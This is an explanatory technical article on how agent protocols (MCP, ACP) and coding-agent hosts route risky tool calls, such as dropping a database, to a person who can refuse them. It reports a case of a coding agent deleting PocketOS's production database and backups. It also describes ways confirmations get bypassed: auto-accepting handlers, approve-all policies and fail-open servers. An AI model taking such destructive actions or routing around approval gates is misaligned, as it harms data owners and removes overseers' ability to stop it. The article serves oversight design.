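# Withholding Agent Actions Where No Person Can See or Stop Them

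## How an agent's action reaches a person who can stop it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as reading a file or deleting a database, and ordinary software carries it out. Developers often put an approval gate in front of the riskier actions, which makes each one wait until someone allows or refuses it. For the gate to work, the software has to show the proposed action to a person and hold it until they answer, but agents now run in many places where this isn't possible, such as scheduled scripts. Some designs therefore allow certain actions only where the software can do both, so an agent may delete a database from an application with a confirmation dialog but not from a script that runs overnight. Engineers disagree about whether this rule is sensible, and companies that publish tools for agents have made opposite choices about it.

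In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane, who was running the agent for PocketOS, emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane pointed out that the hosting provider, Railway, let a single call wipe a storage volume and its backups without confirmation.

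### One call from four places

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software, a server is a program that offers tools, such as database commands, to agents. A company might keep its customer records in a database that agents can work on through such a server. One of the server's tools is "drop database", which deletes a whole database by name. MongoDB, a database company, lists a drop-database tool for its own MCP server in the same table as tools that only run a query or list existing databases.

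Suppose the agent has the job of clearing out old test data and mistakes the customer database for a test copy. It makes a tool call, which is a request to run one named tool with given arguments: drop database, name "customers". The identical call could reach the server from any of these:

- a desktop application, with a person at the keyboard and a dialog box that opens before risky calls
- an application, also with a person at the keyboard, that has no means of relaying a server's questions
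- an unattended build job, meaning a script that compiles and tests software on a schedule with no person present to answer prompts
- a gateway, which forwards calls on behalf of clients unknown to the server

### Where someone could hold the call

The model produces text that names the tool and its arguments, but it cannot act on the database directly. That text goes to the host, the application a person uses to run the agent. The host contains a client, which communicates with one server over the protocol. (Where the difference does not matter, "client" covers both.) Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent, so the host is the first place where a person could see the drop and stop it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, and that a human always be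 able to deny a call. Both recommendations use the word SHOULD, not MUST, which the specification reserves for obligations. The specification prescribes no particular form of user interaction.

If the host lets the drop through, the client sends it to the server. The server has no access to the user's screen, but it can reply with a question instead of a result. The client shows the user the question and returns the answer, which can be accept, decline or cancel. MCP calls this feature elicitation, and a client must declare support for it in its protocol messages. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires servers to handle both a refusal and a client that fails to process the question. It does not specify whether the server should refuse the action or run it in the second case.

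The database makes the last check, and it cannot ask a person for approval. It rejects the drop if the credentials behind the call do not include the right to delete. MongoDB's *Security, Governance, and Auditability* states that a tool fails without the necessary privileges, regardless of the tool's labels or the prompts the user has answered. Once the database accepts the command, it is too late to hold the drop, and recovery depends on backups.

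The host and the server can each ask a person to confirm an action, but they have different information. The host has the whole conversation, so its dialog could show "drop customers" next to the user's instruction to clear out test data. MCP deliberately keeps the full conversation from servers. But the host has only the server's own description of what a tool does, and under the protocol, clients are supposed to treat tool labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even a label written in good faith can mislead. MongoDB's "aggregate" tool is labeled read-only, yet some of the queries it runs write their results to the database and can overwrite existing data. The MongoDB server checks the query for those write steps and requests confirmation if it finds one, whereas a host relying on the label would let the query through.

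### What it takes for a person to stop it

Oversight capacity is the actual ability of a client, and of the people behind it, to let a person refuse an agent's action in time to stop it. The client must display the action accurately and hold it for a decision, a person with the authority to refuse must be present, and a refusal must take effect. A dialog box alone is little evidence that these conditions are met.

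These parts correspond loosely to the conditions in a philosophical account of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Faithful display supplies the knowledge, and waiting and effective refusal supply the causal power. The correspondence is weakest for the person, who can be at the keyboard and entitled to decide but too bored to read the prompt, and no client can make that person pay attention. The paper treats this as a lapse of self-control and gives the example of a job watching over autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander.

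To display the drop faithfully, a dialog must show at least the names of the tool and the database, and preferably that "customers" is the live copy. "Allow the database tool to run?" is not enough because it doesn't name the database. Sterz and colleagues hold that effectiveness consists of moral responsibility and fitting intentions. By that standard, a well-meaning user who clicks "allow" with no way to learn which database is affected is neither an effective overseer nor responsible for the loss.

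The call must wait for the person's answer, so a notification that appears after it has been sent is not enough. The person must also have the authority to decide. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk class, but the wording fits the example, since a junior developer at the desktop application may be able to approve the call but should not be the one deciding what happens to the customer records. MongoDB's server partly addresses this problem. When an agent connects on a user's behalf, it acts under that user's identity and cannot exceed that user's permissions, so whoever answers the prompt could have dropped the database by hand, though the company might not want them to.

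A person's refusal is effective when it prevents the action. If someone declines the prompt on MongoDB's server, the server returns an error and does not run the drop. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for overseers of high-risk systems to be able to override an output and halt the system in a safe state.

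The four clients differ as follows.

| Client | Displayed faithfully | Waits | Person with authority present | Refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop application with a dialog | Yes, if the dialog gives the tool and its full arguments | Yes | Usually | Yes, the call never leaves the host |
| Application that cannot relay questions | Only in a dialog of its own, if it has one | Only at such a dialog | Usually | Only at such a dialog |
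| Unattended build job | No; at best a log entry for later | It could, until a time limit runs out | No | There is nobody to refuse |
| Gateway | Depends on the client behind it | Depends on the client behind it | Depends on the client behind it | Depends on the client behind it |

Applications that cannot relay a server's questions to the user are a difficult case. Harness' *Approvals and safety*, a guide from a company that sells software-delivery tools, lists Cursor and VS Code as supporting such questions, a feature called elicitation, and Claude Desktop as "Not yet". The user could well be the right person to ask, but the server has no way to ask them. The application may well show its own dialog before sending the tool call, but the server cannot tell, because the call it receives is the same either way.

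No person is present during the build job. MongoDB has automated agents connect as a service account, an identity that belongs to a program, so the agent isn't acting on a user's authority either. A build job could stop and leave its question for someone to answer in the morning, but then the build would not finish.

A gateway has no oversight capacity of its own. Whether a server can put a question to a person through it depends on the client making the call, so the answer can change from one call to the next. AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* describes a gateway that reports support for elicitation to the server only if the calling client has declared it. If the server sends a question anyway, the gateway returns an error. AWS advises server developers to prepare a fallback for this case, "such as using default values or skipping the operation". If the operation is a database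 drop, skipping it leaves the database in place, but a default value of "yes" would delete it without anyone having answered the question.

### Safe defaults, and two meanings of "capability"

In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight computer security principles for this sort of choice. One of them, least privilege, means giving every program and user only the access that the task needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. An agent that tidies up test data does not need permission to drop the customer database. Without that permission, the database rejects a mistaken call to drop it, even if nobody anticipated the mistake.

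Under fail-safe defaults, an idea that Saltzer and Schroeder credit to E. Glaser in 1965, a system starts with no access and identifies the conditions for granting it. They argue that a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to end in refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a fault in a mechanism that lists what to forbid tends to end in access, which can go unnoticed in normal use. If the server wrongly refuses the build job, the build breaks and a developer looks into it the next day, but if it runs drops without approval, there is no sign that a gate is missing until the agent gets a drop wrong.

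A system fails closed if it refuses the action when the approval gate is missing or gives no answer, and fails open if it runs the action anyway. MongoDB's server fails open, running the tool without a prompt if the client does not support elicitation. Harness's server blocks deletions from such clients but lets other changes proceed. MITRE, a US non-profit, lists failing open in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. *CWE-636* describes a design that responds to an error or failure by falling back to a less secure state than other available options, typically because its designers want to "fail functional" and save on administration and support. That description fits MongoDB's skipped prompt imperfectly, because a client that cannot relay questions lacks an optional feature rather than having an error. If the host application has already asked the user, a second prompt from the server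 might add very little.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review but isn't necessarily bad. They also described something close to an approval gate, which they called a "prescript". This is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, and it is meant to make room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

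Saltzer and Schroeder also use the term "capability", which means something very different in MCP. For them, a capability is an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it has authority to use a particular object. In MCP, a capability is a feature that one side states it supports, such as elicitation. Nobody issues it and any program can write it into a message, so "declared capability" is the clearer name. MCP's page on tools uses both senses. Its section on declared features is headed "Capabilities", and a later warning says that, on servers that authenticate their callers, an identifier for stored data is "a name, not a capability". A server that releases "drop database" to any client declaring elicitation is relying on the client's statement, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder would have wanted proof of authority.

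### Four answers and two questions

When the server has no way to ask anyone about the drop, it can refuse, on the ground that a failed build does less harm than a lost database. Or it can run the tool, on the ground that approval is the host's job and the user chose the host. The operator can limit the agent's access beforehand, with a read-only account or a sandbox tier (one of several fixed levels of access to files, network and commands), so that the call can do little harm. An automated reviewer, such as a second model, can also judge the call in the person's place.

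The choice among these depends heavily on whether people who are asked catch bad actions. If most of them approve requests without checking, a server gains little safety by refusing the build job's request but granting the desktop application's, and limits on access or an automated reviewer look better. The choice also depends heavily on whether a server can rely on what a client declares. A misdeclaration is a mismatch between the oversight capacity a client declares and the capacity it has, and it can happen without bad faith. Some sample code in AWS's guide declares support for elicitation and then accepts the confirmation automatically, as a stand-in for a real prompt. If a developer left it that way, the server would receive the same "accept" that it gets when a person has read the dialog and agreed.

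## How a client declares what it can show and ask

An MCP server checks a field in the client's messages to determine whether it can ask anyone about an action such as "drop database". A release of the protocol dated July 28, 2026 changed the field's location and how long a server may rely on it. Servers that had trouble asking questions can now do so more easily, but they have more difficulty hiding a tool from clients that cannot ask a person.

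### One declaration per session

Up to the revision dated 2025-11-25, a client and a server began with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` message with the protocol version it requested, its name, and its capabilities. The server replied with the same kind of information about itself, and the client confirmed. Later messages did not repeat the capabilities, so the server had to store whether the client supported elicitation for the rest of the session.

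*Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) proposed ending the handshake because it relied on the server storing what the client had declared. Large services run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which sends each request to any available copy, but only the copy that took part in the handshake had the client's declarations. Operators had to tie each client to one copy, and if that copy crashed, the client had to start again.

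It was also unclear how long a session lasted. Alexander (2026) reports in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web clients typically opened one per page load. A desktop application's declaration could therefore be hours old when the agent tried to drop a database.

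Elicitation was especially awkward under this design. To ask about the drop, the server had to send the client its own request while the tool call was still open, keep the connection open until the user answered, and match the answer to the waiting call. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, runs its server without sessions and had put off elicitation for this reason. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomes the new design because it lets the company's tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data. Before the new design, a prompt could be missing because of either the server or the client.

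### A declaration on every request

The 2026 release has no handshake. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* requires each request to carry the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a metadata field called `_meta`. From the desktop application in the running example, the call to drop the database would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
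  "params": {
    "name": "drop-database",
    "arguments": { "database": "customers" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `elicitation` entry lets the server send the user a question, and `form` is the kind of question this client can display. A client with no optional features sends an empty object, `{}`, as its capabilities. It can't leave the field out, because the server must reject a request without it as malformed. The server can therefore distinguish a client with no optional features from one that omitted the field by mistake.

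One level further down, an empty object has a different meaning. Model Context Protocol treats `"elicitation": {}` as support for forms, for compatibility with older clients. A server that reads the empty entry as a lack of support could refuse a client that can ask the user for input.

A server may not infer a client's capabilities from earlier requests. Suppose the desktop application declares elicitation when it requests the list of tools, but five minutes later sends the drop and declares no capabilities (`{}`). The server must treat the drop as coming from a client that cannot ask the user, even if both requests arrived over the same connection.

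Declaring capabilities on each request suits clients whose access to a person changes from call to call. A gateway can pass on each caller's own declaration, whereas under the handshake a gateway that shared one session among several callers had a single declaration for all of them. A host that runs agents interactively by day and on a schedule at night could declare elicitation only by day, though it's not clear that the specification allows this. Hefner and Roth describe the field as covering the client's capabilities "for this specific request", which suggests that it does. But the specification's elicitation page requires any client that supports elicitation to declare it on each request, and does not specify whether a client still "supports" it when no user is present.

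### The question and the repeated call

If the server wants confirmation before a drop, it follows a pattern that Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out. It answers the call with a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_drop": {
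        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete the LIVE database 'customers'?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "default": false }
            },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "(text that only the server can interpret)"
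  }
}
```

This reply ends the first request. The database is untouched, and the server does not need to remember that it asked. The client shows the question, collects the answer, and sends the whole call again under a new id with the answer attached. In this case the user sees the word "live" and declines:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "drop-database",
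    "arguments": { "database": "customers" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_drop": { "action": "decline" }
    },
    "requestState": "(the same text, unchanged)",
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

If the user had agreed, the answer would have been `"action": "accept"` with `"content": { "confirm": true }`, and the server would have run the drop and returned an ordinary result. The remaining answer, `cancel`, covers a user who closes the dialog without choosing and technical failures such as a page that does not load. The specification suggests that a server might offer alternatives after a decline and ask again later after a cancel. It also lets servers repeat a question until they have what they need. Repeated requests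 to confirm a drop could wear the user down, so a cautious server would stop at the first decline.

An "accept" means only that the user submitted the form. In this example they could submit it with the confirmation box unticked, so the server has to check the box's value as well. Clients that support default values should fill them in before the user sees the form, so if the server's author had set the default to `true`, the user would see a box that was already ticked.

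Under the new pattern, servers must not assume that a client will answer or try again. If the user goes to lunch or the laptop crashes, the second call never arrives and the server does nothing to the database. The gate fails closed without a timer, as long as the server asks before it does any of the work. A server that held a call open under the older design needed a rule for what to do when time ran out.

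The server keeps no record of its question, so the second call must carry one in `requestState`. The client must return this value unchanged, but the server must still treat it as something an attacker could have written. If the value affects authorization or what the tool does, the server must use a cryptographic check that detects tampering. The specification recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time, and a digest (a short fingerprint) of the original request's main parameters. Without the digest, an approval to drop "test_copy" might count toward a call that names "customers".

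These measures do not guarantee that an approval works only once, so a server that needs that guarantee has to keep its own record of used approvals. Reusing an approval matters less for dropping a database than for making a payment, because a second drop does nothing unless someone has restored the database in the meantime.

MCP has few requirements for what the user sees. The client must make clear which server is asking, offer ways to decline and cancel, and let the user review a form before sending it. Forms can contain only simple fields, such as text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and choices from a list, so a server can't use one to show a structured preview of the records it is about to delete. Any warning that "customers" is the live copy therefore has to go in the message text, and it will appear only if the server's author thinks to include it.

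The last handshake-era revision includes a second mode of elicitation, called URL mode (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The server supplies a web address, and the client shows it to the user and opens it if they consent. The designers intended this mode for passwords, payments and logins to other services, which should not pass through the client. An "accept" in this mode means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server finds out separately what they did there.

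A server could put its confirmation for the drop on such a page. The answer would then come from the user's browser and bypass the client, and the specification requires the server to verify who opened the page before accepting information from them. This would be better evidence that a particular person agreed than a form the client returns. However, the user would have to go to a browser for every approval, and the method works only with clients that declare `url`, because servers may not use a mode the client has not declared.

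### When the client has not declared elicitation

The unattended build job sends the same tool call, but with `{}` as its capabilities. The server may not send it a question. If the server cannot process the call without an answer, it must return an error that lists what is missing:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "error": {
    "code": -32021,
    "message": "Missing required client capability",
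    "data": {
      "requiredCapabilities": { "elicitation": { "form": {} } }
    }
  }
}
```

Hefner and Roth's proposal numbered this error -32003. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the maintainers then reserved the range from -32020 to -32099 for errors that the specification defines, and renumbered this one to -32021. Clients must not attach a fixed meaning to codes in the old number's range, so a server built from the proposal may refuse a call and return a code that the client cannot interpret.

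The protocol standardizes how a server refuses a call but doesn't oblige any server to fail closed. The rule applies only if processing the call "requires" the capability, and the server's author decides whether it does. An author who considers confirmation optional can run the drop without it and still comply, as MongoDB's server does.

The reason the call failed may never reach the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates protocol errors, such as this one, from errors that a tool reports while running. It recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself, but only permits them to pass on protocol errors. A well-designed host could read the list of missing capabilities and tell the developer the next morning that this step needs a client that can relay questions. If the host discards those details, the agent is left with a failed step and no explanation.

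The application that has a user at the keyboard but cannot relay questions also sends `{}`, so it gets the same error even if that user has just approved the drop in the host's own dialog.

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* lets a server support older, handshake-based clients alongside newer ones. Such a server has to look for the declaration in an older client's handshake, where it covers the whole session or process, and in each request from a newer client. If the server supports only the new version, an older client cannot use it, even if it has a person available.

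### Leaving the tool off the list

A server could try to avoid the refusal by never offering the tool. A client sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools a server has, and the host normally gives the list to the model. If "drop database" isn't on the list, the model has little reason to plan a drop.

The handshake made this simple to build. *Dynamic tool registration based on MCP client capabilities* (mattpodwysocki, 2026) added it to a server for Mapbox, a mapping company, in January 2026. The server registers 23 tools before a client connects. If the client then declares that it supports elicitation, the server adds a second group of tools and notifies the client that the list has changed. The developer wanted users to see only tools that would work in their client.

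The second group was empty at the time of the merge. An early version had put two preview tools in it, but the code that let them ask questions was still on a separate branch, and the developer found that the move had made the tools unavailable to every client.

The same change shows what developers do when there is no declaration to check. The server had two fallback tools for clients that could not read its documentation directly, an ability that MCP clients do not declare. An early version checked for a declaration anyway, found none, and so gave every client the tools. The developer then limited them to clients with "claude" in their name. A reviewer pointed out that other clients might need the tools too, so the developer offered them to every client except those on a list of known clients. Finally, the developer dropped name checks and had users set an environment variable. The current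 specification discourages name checks for such purposes because clients report their own names and the protocol does not verify them.

Since July 2026, a server's list of tools must not vary by connection or as a side effect of other requests. Alexander's main argument for this rule is that it lets clients fetch lists less often. If any server might tailor its list to the session, a client has to fetch the list again in every session, even from servers whose tools never change. An agent that starts 50 short-lived subagents that all use the same 10 servers would then need 500 requests where 10 would be enough. Making sessions optional would not have helped, because a client can't know in advance which servers use them.

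The list may still vary by the authorization on the request, so a server can show "drop database" only to callers whose credentials allow it. The specification allows this because credentials arrive with each request and do not belong to the connection. Declared capabilities now arrive with each request too, so the same reasoning seems to cover them. Alexander's proposal also leaves open other reasons for a list to change, but the specification mentions only authorization. A server can probably hide "drop database" from clients that do not declare elicitation, though no rule explicitly permits it.

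Caching makes hiding actions unreliable in any case, because a client may receive a stored list that was made for a client with different capabilities. Each list has a lifetime and a scope. A cache may give a "public" list to any user, but may share a "private" list only among requests with the same authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) identifies a stored list by the request method and the parameters "that affect the result", such as a resource's address or a page marker. Clients send their capabilities inside the parameters, so a strict reading would include them, but the page does not name them. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, which documents the official Python library, does not name them either. That library separates entries by the server's address, the caller's authorization and the protocol version.

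Suppose the desktop application and the build job use the same credentials and share a cache. If the desktop application fetches the list first, the build job's model receives "drop database" and may plan to use it. If the build job fetches it first, the tool is missing from the desktop application until the cache entry expires, which can take up to 24 hours in the Python library. Each Python client keeps a separate cache in memory by default, so this happens only with a shared store or a host that passes one list to all its subagents. Alexander's proposal was meant to make that kind of sharing possible.

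A server can prevent most of this by marking its list as private and immediately out of date, which is the Python library's default. Clients then fetch the list each time, so caching no longer saves requests. A client may still use an old list if a new request fails.

The server needs to check each call when it arrives, whatever its list contains, because a model may know the tool's name from a cached list or an earlier conversation. Alexander uses such a check for a similar dependency. The old rules would have allowed a database server to hide its query tool until the agent had connected to a database. Under the new rules, the query tool is always listed, and a call without a valid connection fails with an error message containing an instruction to connect first. "Drop database" could likewise appear on every list, with the need for confirmation stated in its description, and fail for clients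 that cannot ask for it.

Refusing at call time also lets the server take the arguments into account. A tool list can only show or hide a whole tool, but at call time the server can let the build job drop a temporary test database and still require confirmation to drop "customers". The drawback is that an agent may get halfway through a plan before it finds that it cannot finish. A clear tool description should reduce this problem if the model acts on it.

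### Permission requests in code editors

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects code editors to coding agents. The editor is the client, as it often is in MCP, but on the other side is the agent itself, whereas an MCP client talks to a server that offers tools. ACP still uses a handshake. Under Agent Client Protocol's *Initialization*, an editor that lets the agent read files through it, but not write files or run commands, would include the following in its opening message:

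```json
{
  "protocolVersion": 1,
  "clientCapabilities": {
    "fs": { "readTextFile": true, "writeTextFile": false },
    "terminal": false
  }
}
```

Under the Agent Client Protocol, agents must treat any capability the editor doesn't declare as unsupported. The protocol's *Schema* sets file reading, file writing and terminal access to false by default. Agents must not call the terminal methods, which run commands in the editor's environment, unless the editor has declared support for them.

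Permission works differently because an editor doesn't declare that it can ask the user, and has no standard way to declare that it can't. To get approval for a tool call, an agent sends the editor a `session/request_permission` message with details of the call and a set of options for the user. Agent Client Protocol lists this among the baseline methods for clients, and its version 2 documentation keeps it there. An ACP agent can therefore assume that every client will handle the request, whereas an MCP server has to plan for clients that cannot ask.

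That assumption has limits. The agent decides which operations are sensitive enough to need permission. In the running example, the agent treats "customers" as a disposable test copy, so it might classify the deletion as routine and never ask. Agents can also have several modes, such as "ask" and "code", which differ in when they request permission. The user can switch modes, but the agent may also switch on its own and notify the editor. Finally, the schema specifies only that the client "should" present the options to the user.

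A client with no user still has to answer permission requests. Agentic, a software library that supports ACP, offers three policies for handling them: pass them to the host application, approve them all, or reject them all. Under the approve-all policy, the agent gets approval without anyone seeing the request.

Elicitation also became a stable part of ACP on July 24, 2026 (Agent Client Protocol, 2026). Editors must declare each elicitation mode they support. An agent can therefore count on the permission method, but it must check what the editor supports before asking other questions, such as which of several configurations the user prefers.

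Setting `terminal` to false prevents an agent from using the editor's terminal, but the agent is a separate program and can often still run commands in a terminal of its own. The best evidence is Agent Client Protocol's *client filesystem terminal capabilities*, a proposal to remove the file and terminal capabilities in version 2 of the protocol. It explains that few clients other than code editors could offer these features, that support among editors was mixed, and that most agents kept using their usual implementations. Under a companion proposal, Agent Client Protocol's *terminal output*, the agent would own every terminal and the editor would display the output.

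In ACP, a missing terminal capability limits how the agent works with the editor more than what the agent can do. If the agent's own terminal can reach the customer database with valid credentials, an editor that declares no terminal does not prevent the drop. Similarly, an MCP server that refuses the call protects the database only if the agent's permissions and sandbox block every other route to it.

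### Whether anyone is there, and what they have seen

A client that declares elicitation can process a question from a server, but there may be no one there to read it. In the official Ruby library, which Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* documents, a developer registers code called a handler to deal with questions. The library runs the handler and resends the tool call automatically. The handler could open a dialog box, or it could accept automatically, as AWS's sample code does, although accepting automatically breaks the requirement to give users a way to decline.

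MCP also has no standard capability for declaring that a host shows ordinary tool calls to the user before sending them. The server therefore can't distinguish an application that does this but can't relay questions from the unattended build job. A script with an automatic handler could declare support for questions, so it would appear better supervised than either. ACP has a similar gap, because every client must implement the permission method, whether or not it has a user.

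Developers could add the missing declaration to MCP through an extension. The 2026 release lets clients and servers declare extensions, which are optional features outside the core protocol with settings that their designers define. A host could declare that a person approves each tool call before it leaves the application, and perhaps which details that person sees. A server that trusted the host could then skip its own prompt and would no longer have to refuse a drop that the user had already approved. But the declaration would still come from the client, and the server would have no better way to check it than it has for elicitation.

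## The case for refusing the action when nobody can be asked

A person at the desktop application can decline the drop. If the server runs the same call without a prompt when the build job sends it, the agent can do more when nobody is watching than when somebody is. The case for failing closed starts from this oddity. Failing closed limits an unattended agent to the actions that the server runs without asking anyone, which the agent could already take at the desktop. Failing open also lets it take the actions that the server would otherwise run only after someone agrees.

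Failing open also gives developers who find the prompts annoying a reason to stop declaring elicitation, because the prompts then disappear while the tools keep working. If the server refuses instead, a developer who drops the declaration loses the tool. But refusal can also encourage developers to get the tool back by declaring elicitation and accepting every question automatically.

Another argument is that a server's author usually has the best information about which of its actions are destructive. AWS publishes a server that lets agents run commands against an AWS account. An optional setting limits the server to read-only operations by checking each command against a list of known read-only actions. A host would struggle to maintain such a list for every server it connects to.

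Even this list has gaps. AWS warns that "read-only" describes a command's effect on the account, not on the local disk, where the command can still write files. The server also has no access to the conversation, so its author can establish that a drop is destructive but not that a given drop is a mistake. That is a good reason for the server to ask for confirmation. Whether it should refuse when nobody can answer depends on how much harm would come from wrongly refusing and from wrongly proceeding.

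Suppose that a fraction p of unattended drops are mistakes, that a mistaken drop costs L, and that refusing a legitimate one costs c. Refusing is cheaper on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + L).

If a broken build wastes an hour and a lost database wastes 30 hours, the length of the PocketOS outage, refusing to drop databases saves time overall once more than one drop in 31 is a mistake. If the data has no backup, the loss L is far larger and the threshold falls close to zero. For a query that only reads a few records, L is usually small and refusing is rarely worthwhile.

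This reasoning holds only if the refused action can wait, and some can't. AWS's sample list of commands that need consent includes stopping a virtual machine. A scheduled job might be trying to stop a machine that is running up a large bill or that an attacker controls, and refusing would then allow damage that nobody can repair in the morning.

### Servers that decline

Nuxt, a framework for building websites, has a toolkit for writing MCP servers. Nuxt's *Request input from users with elicitation* advises developers to check whether the client supports the kind of question they need, and its example returns a plain sentence if the client doesn't. Applied to the running example, the pattern looks like this:

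```typescript
const user = useMcpElicitation()

if (!user.supports('form')) {
  return 'Nothing was deleted. Use a client that can ask you to confirm.'
}
if (!await user.confirm(`Delete the LIVE database ${name}?`)) {
  return 'Aborted.'
}
await dropDatabase(name)
```

The deletion comes last, so the code reaches it only if the client can prompt the user and the user has agreed. If a developer forgets the first check, `confirm` still prevents the deletion by raising an error on a client that can't prompt the user. `confirm` returns true only if the user ticks the box and submits the form.

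The build job's agent receives the refusal as an ordinary result, so the model is likely to see it, which isn't guaranteed with the protocol's own error. But the refusal needs careful wording. Nuxt's version suggests Cursor or Claude Desktop as interactive clients, while Harness's guide lists Claude Desktop as not yet supporting elicitation. If that's still true, a user who follows the advice could get the same refusal. Nuxt's example for connecting a GitHub account is better because, if the client can't open a web page for the user, the tool returns the address and suggests trying again afterwards.

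Nuxt leaves the choice to the developer, and another of its examples catches the error and reports that it is "falling back to defaults". This may be harmless when a tool only needs a preference, but defaults can also trigger actions. Nuxt's sample tool for publishing a software release has a "notify subscribers" option that is on by default, and nobody can unsend those notices.

AWS chose refusal for a tool that changes permissions. An MCP tool in its IAM Policy Autopilot responds to an "access denied" error by writing a policy that grants the missing permission, then applies it after the user confirms. According to NewReleases' *github awslabs/iam-policy-autopilot 0.2.2*, a copy of the release notes, the tool now fails when the client does not support elicitation. Without that rule, an agent that lacked permission to drop "customers" might be able to get it without anyone's agreement. The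 same release stopped the tool from accepting a ready-made policy from its caller. The tool now derives the policy from the error message and shows it to the user, so the model no longer writes the text that the user approves.

The documentation for AWS's API server is less clear. If an operator turns on `REQUIRE_MUTATION_CONSENT`, which is off by default, the server asks for consent before any operation that isn't read-only. Operators can also list individual commands that need consent. AWS says both features require a client that supports elicitation, but doesn't say whether the server refuses or runs the command if the client lacks that support. To make sure the build job can't run the command, an operator can add it to a separate list of forbidden commands or remove the permission from the job's credentials.

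A server can also fail open by accident. AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) reports that some versions of this server could keep running after a failed start without enforcing the operator's policy. AWS fixed the fault in version 1.3.47 and has since replaced the server.

A server can sensibly refuse unconfirmed actions only if it can request confirmation from the clients able to give it. Before the July 2026 protocol, Supabase's server had no easy way to request confirmation, so refusing unconfirmed deletions would have blocked them even for users at a screen. According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement, Supabase also wants users to confirm the cost of a new project before a tool creates one. Refusing to create the project when nobody can answer would do little harm, because the project can usually wait.

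### Coding agents with nobody at the keyboard

Hosts face the same decision when nobody is there to answer one of their own prompts. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has the simplest rule. Its owner can assign the decision `ask_user` to a tool call, and Google's *Policy engine* specifies that the program treats this as `deny` in non-interactive mode. A rule that denies a tool everywhere also removes it from the model's tool list, so the agent doesn't plan to use it. A host can hide a tool more easily than an MCP server can, because the host assembles the list for its own model and doesn't have to account for lists that other clients have cached.

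Developers can run Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from scripts with the command `claude -p`. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, these runs start in Manual mode unless the developer chooses another mode. In an interactive session in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most edits, shell commands and network access. In a scripted run, it denies those actions unless a rule or the developer's own code approves them. It can still read files in its working folder and run read-only shell commands.

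This default, under which a script that sets no mode gets refusals, is recent. Before version 2.1.302, some scripted runs could start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. This depended on whether the program had fetched certain settings from Anthropic, so the same call could be refused on one machine and sent to the reviewer on another. Interactive sessions have moved the other way and now normally start in auto mode, so a developer at the terminal sees fewer prompts than before.

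Anthropic also documents the order in which Claude Code checks a call. Suppose the build job's agent asks to drop "customers":

1. Hooks, which are the owner's own scripts, can deny the call or allow it, subject to the next two steps.
2. A deny rule blocks the call, even if a hook has allowed it.
3. An ask rule sends the call to the owner's callback, a function that answers prompts in place of a dialog.
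4. The permission mode may approve the call.
5. An allow rule may approve it.
6. If nothing has settled the matter, the callback decides.

If the job has no callback, Claude Code denies the drop at the end of this list. The owner doesn't have to anticipate the mistake, because any action that needs approval fails without it.

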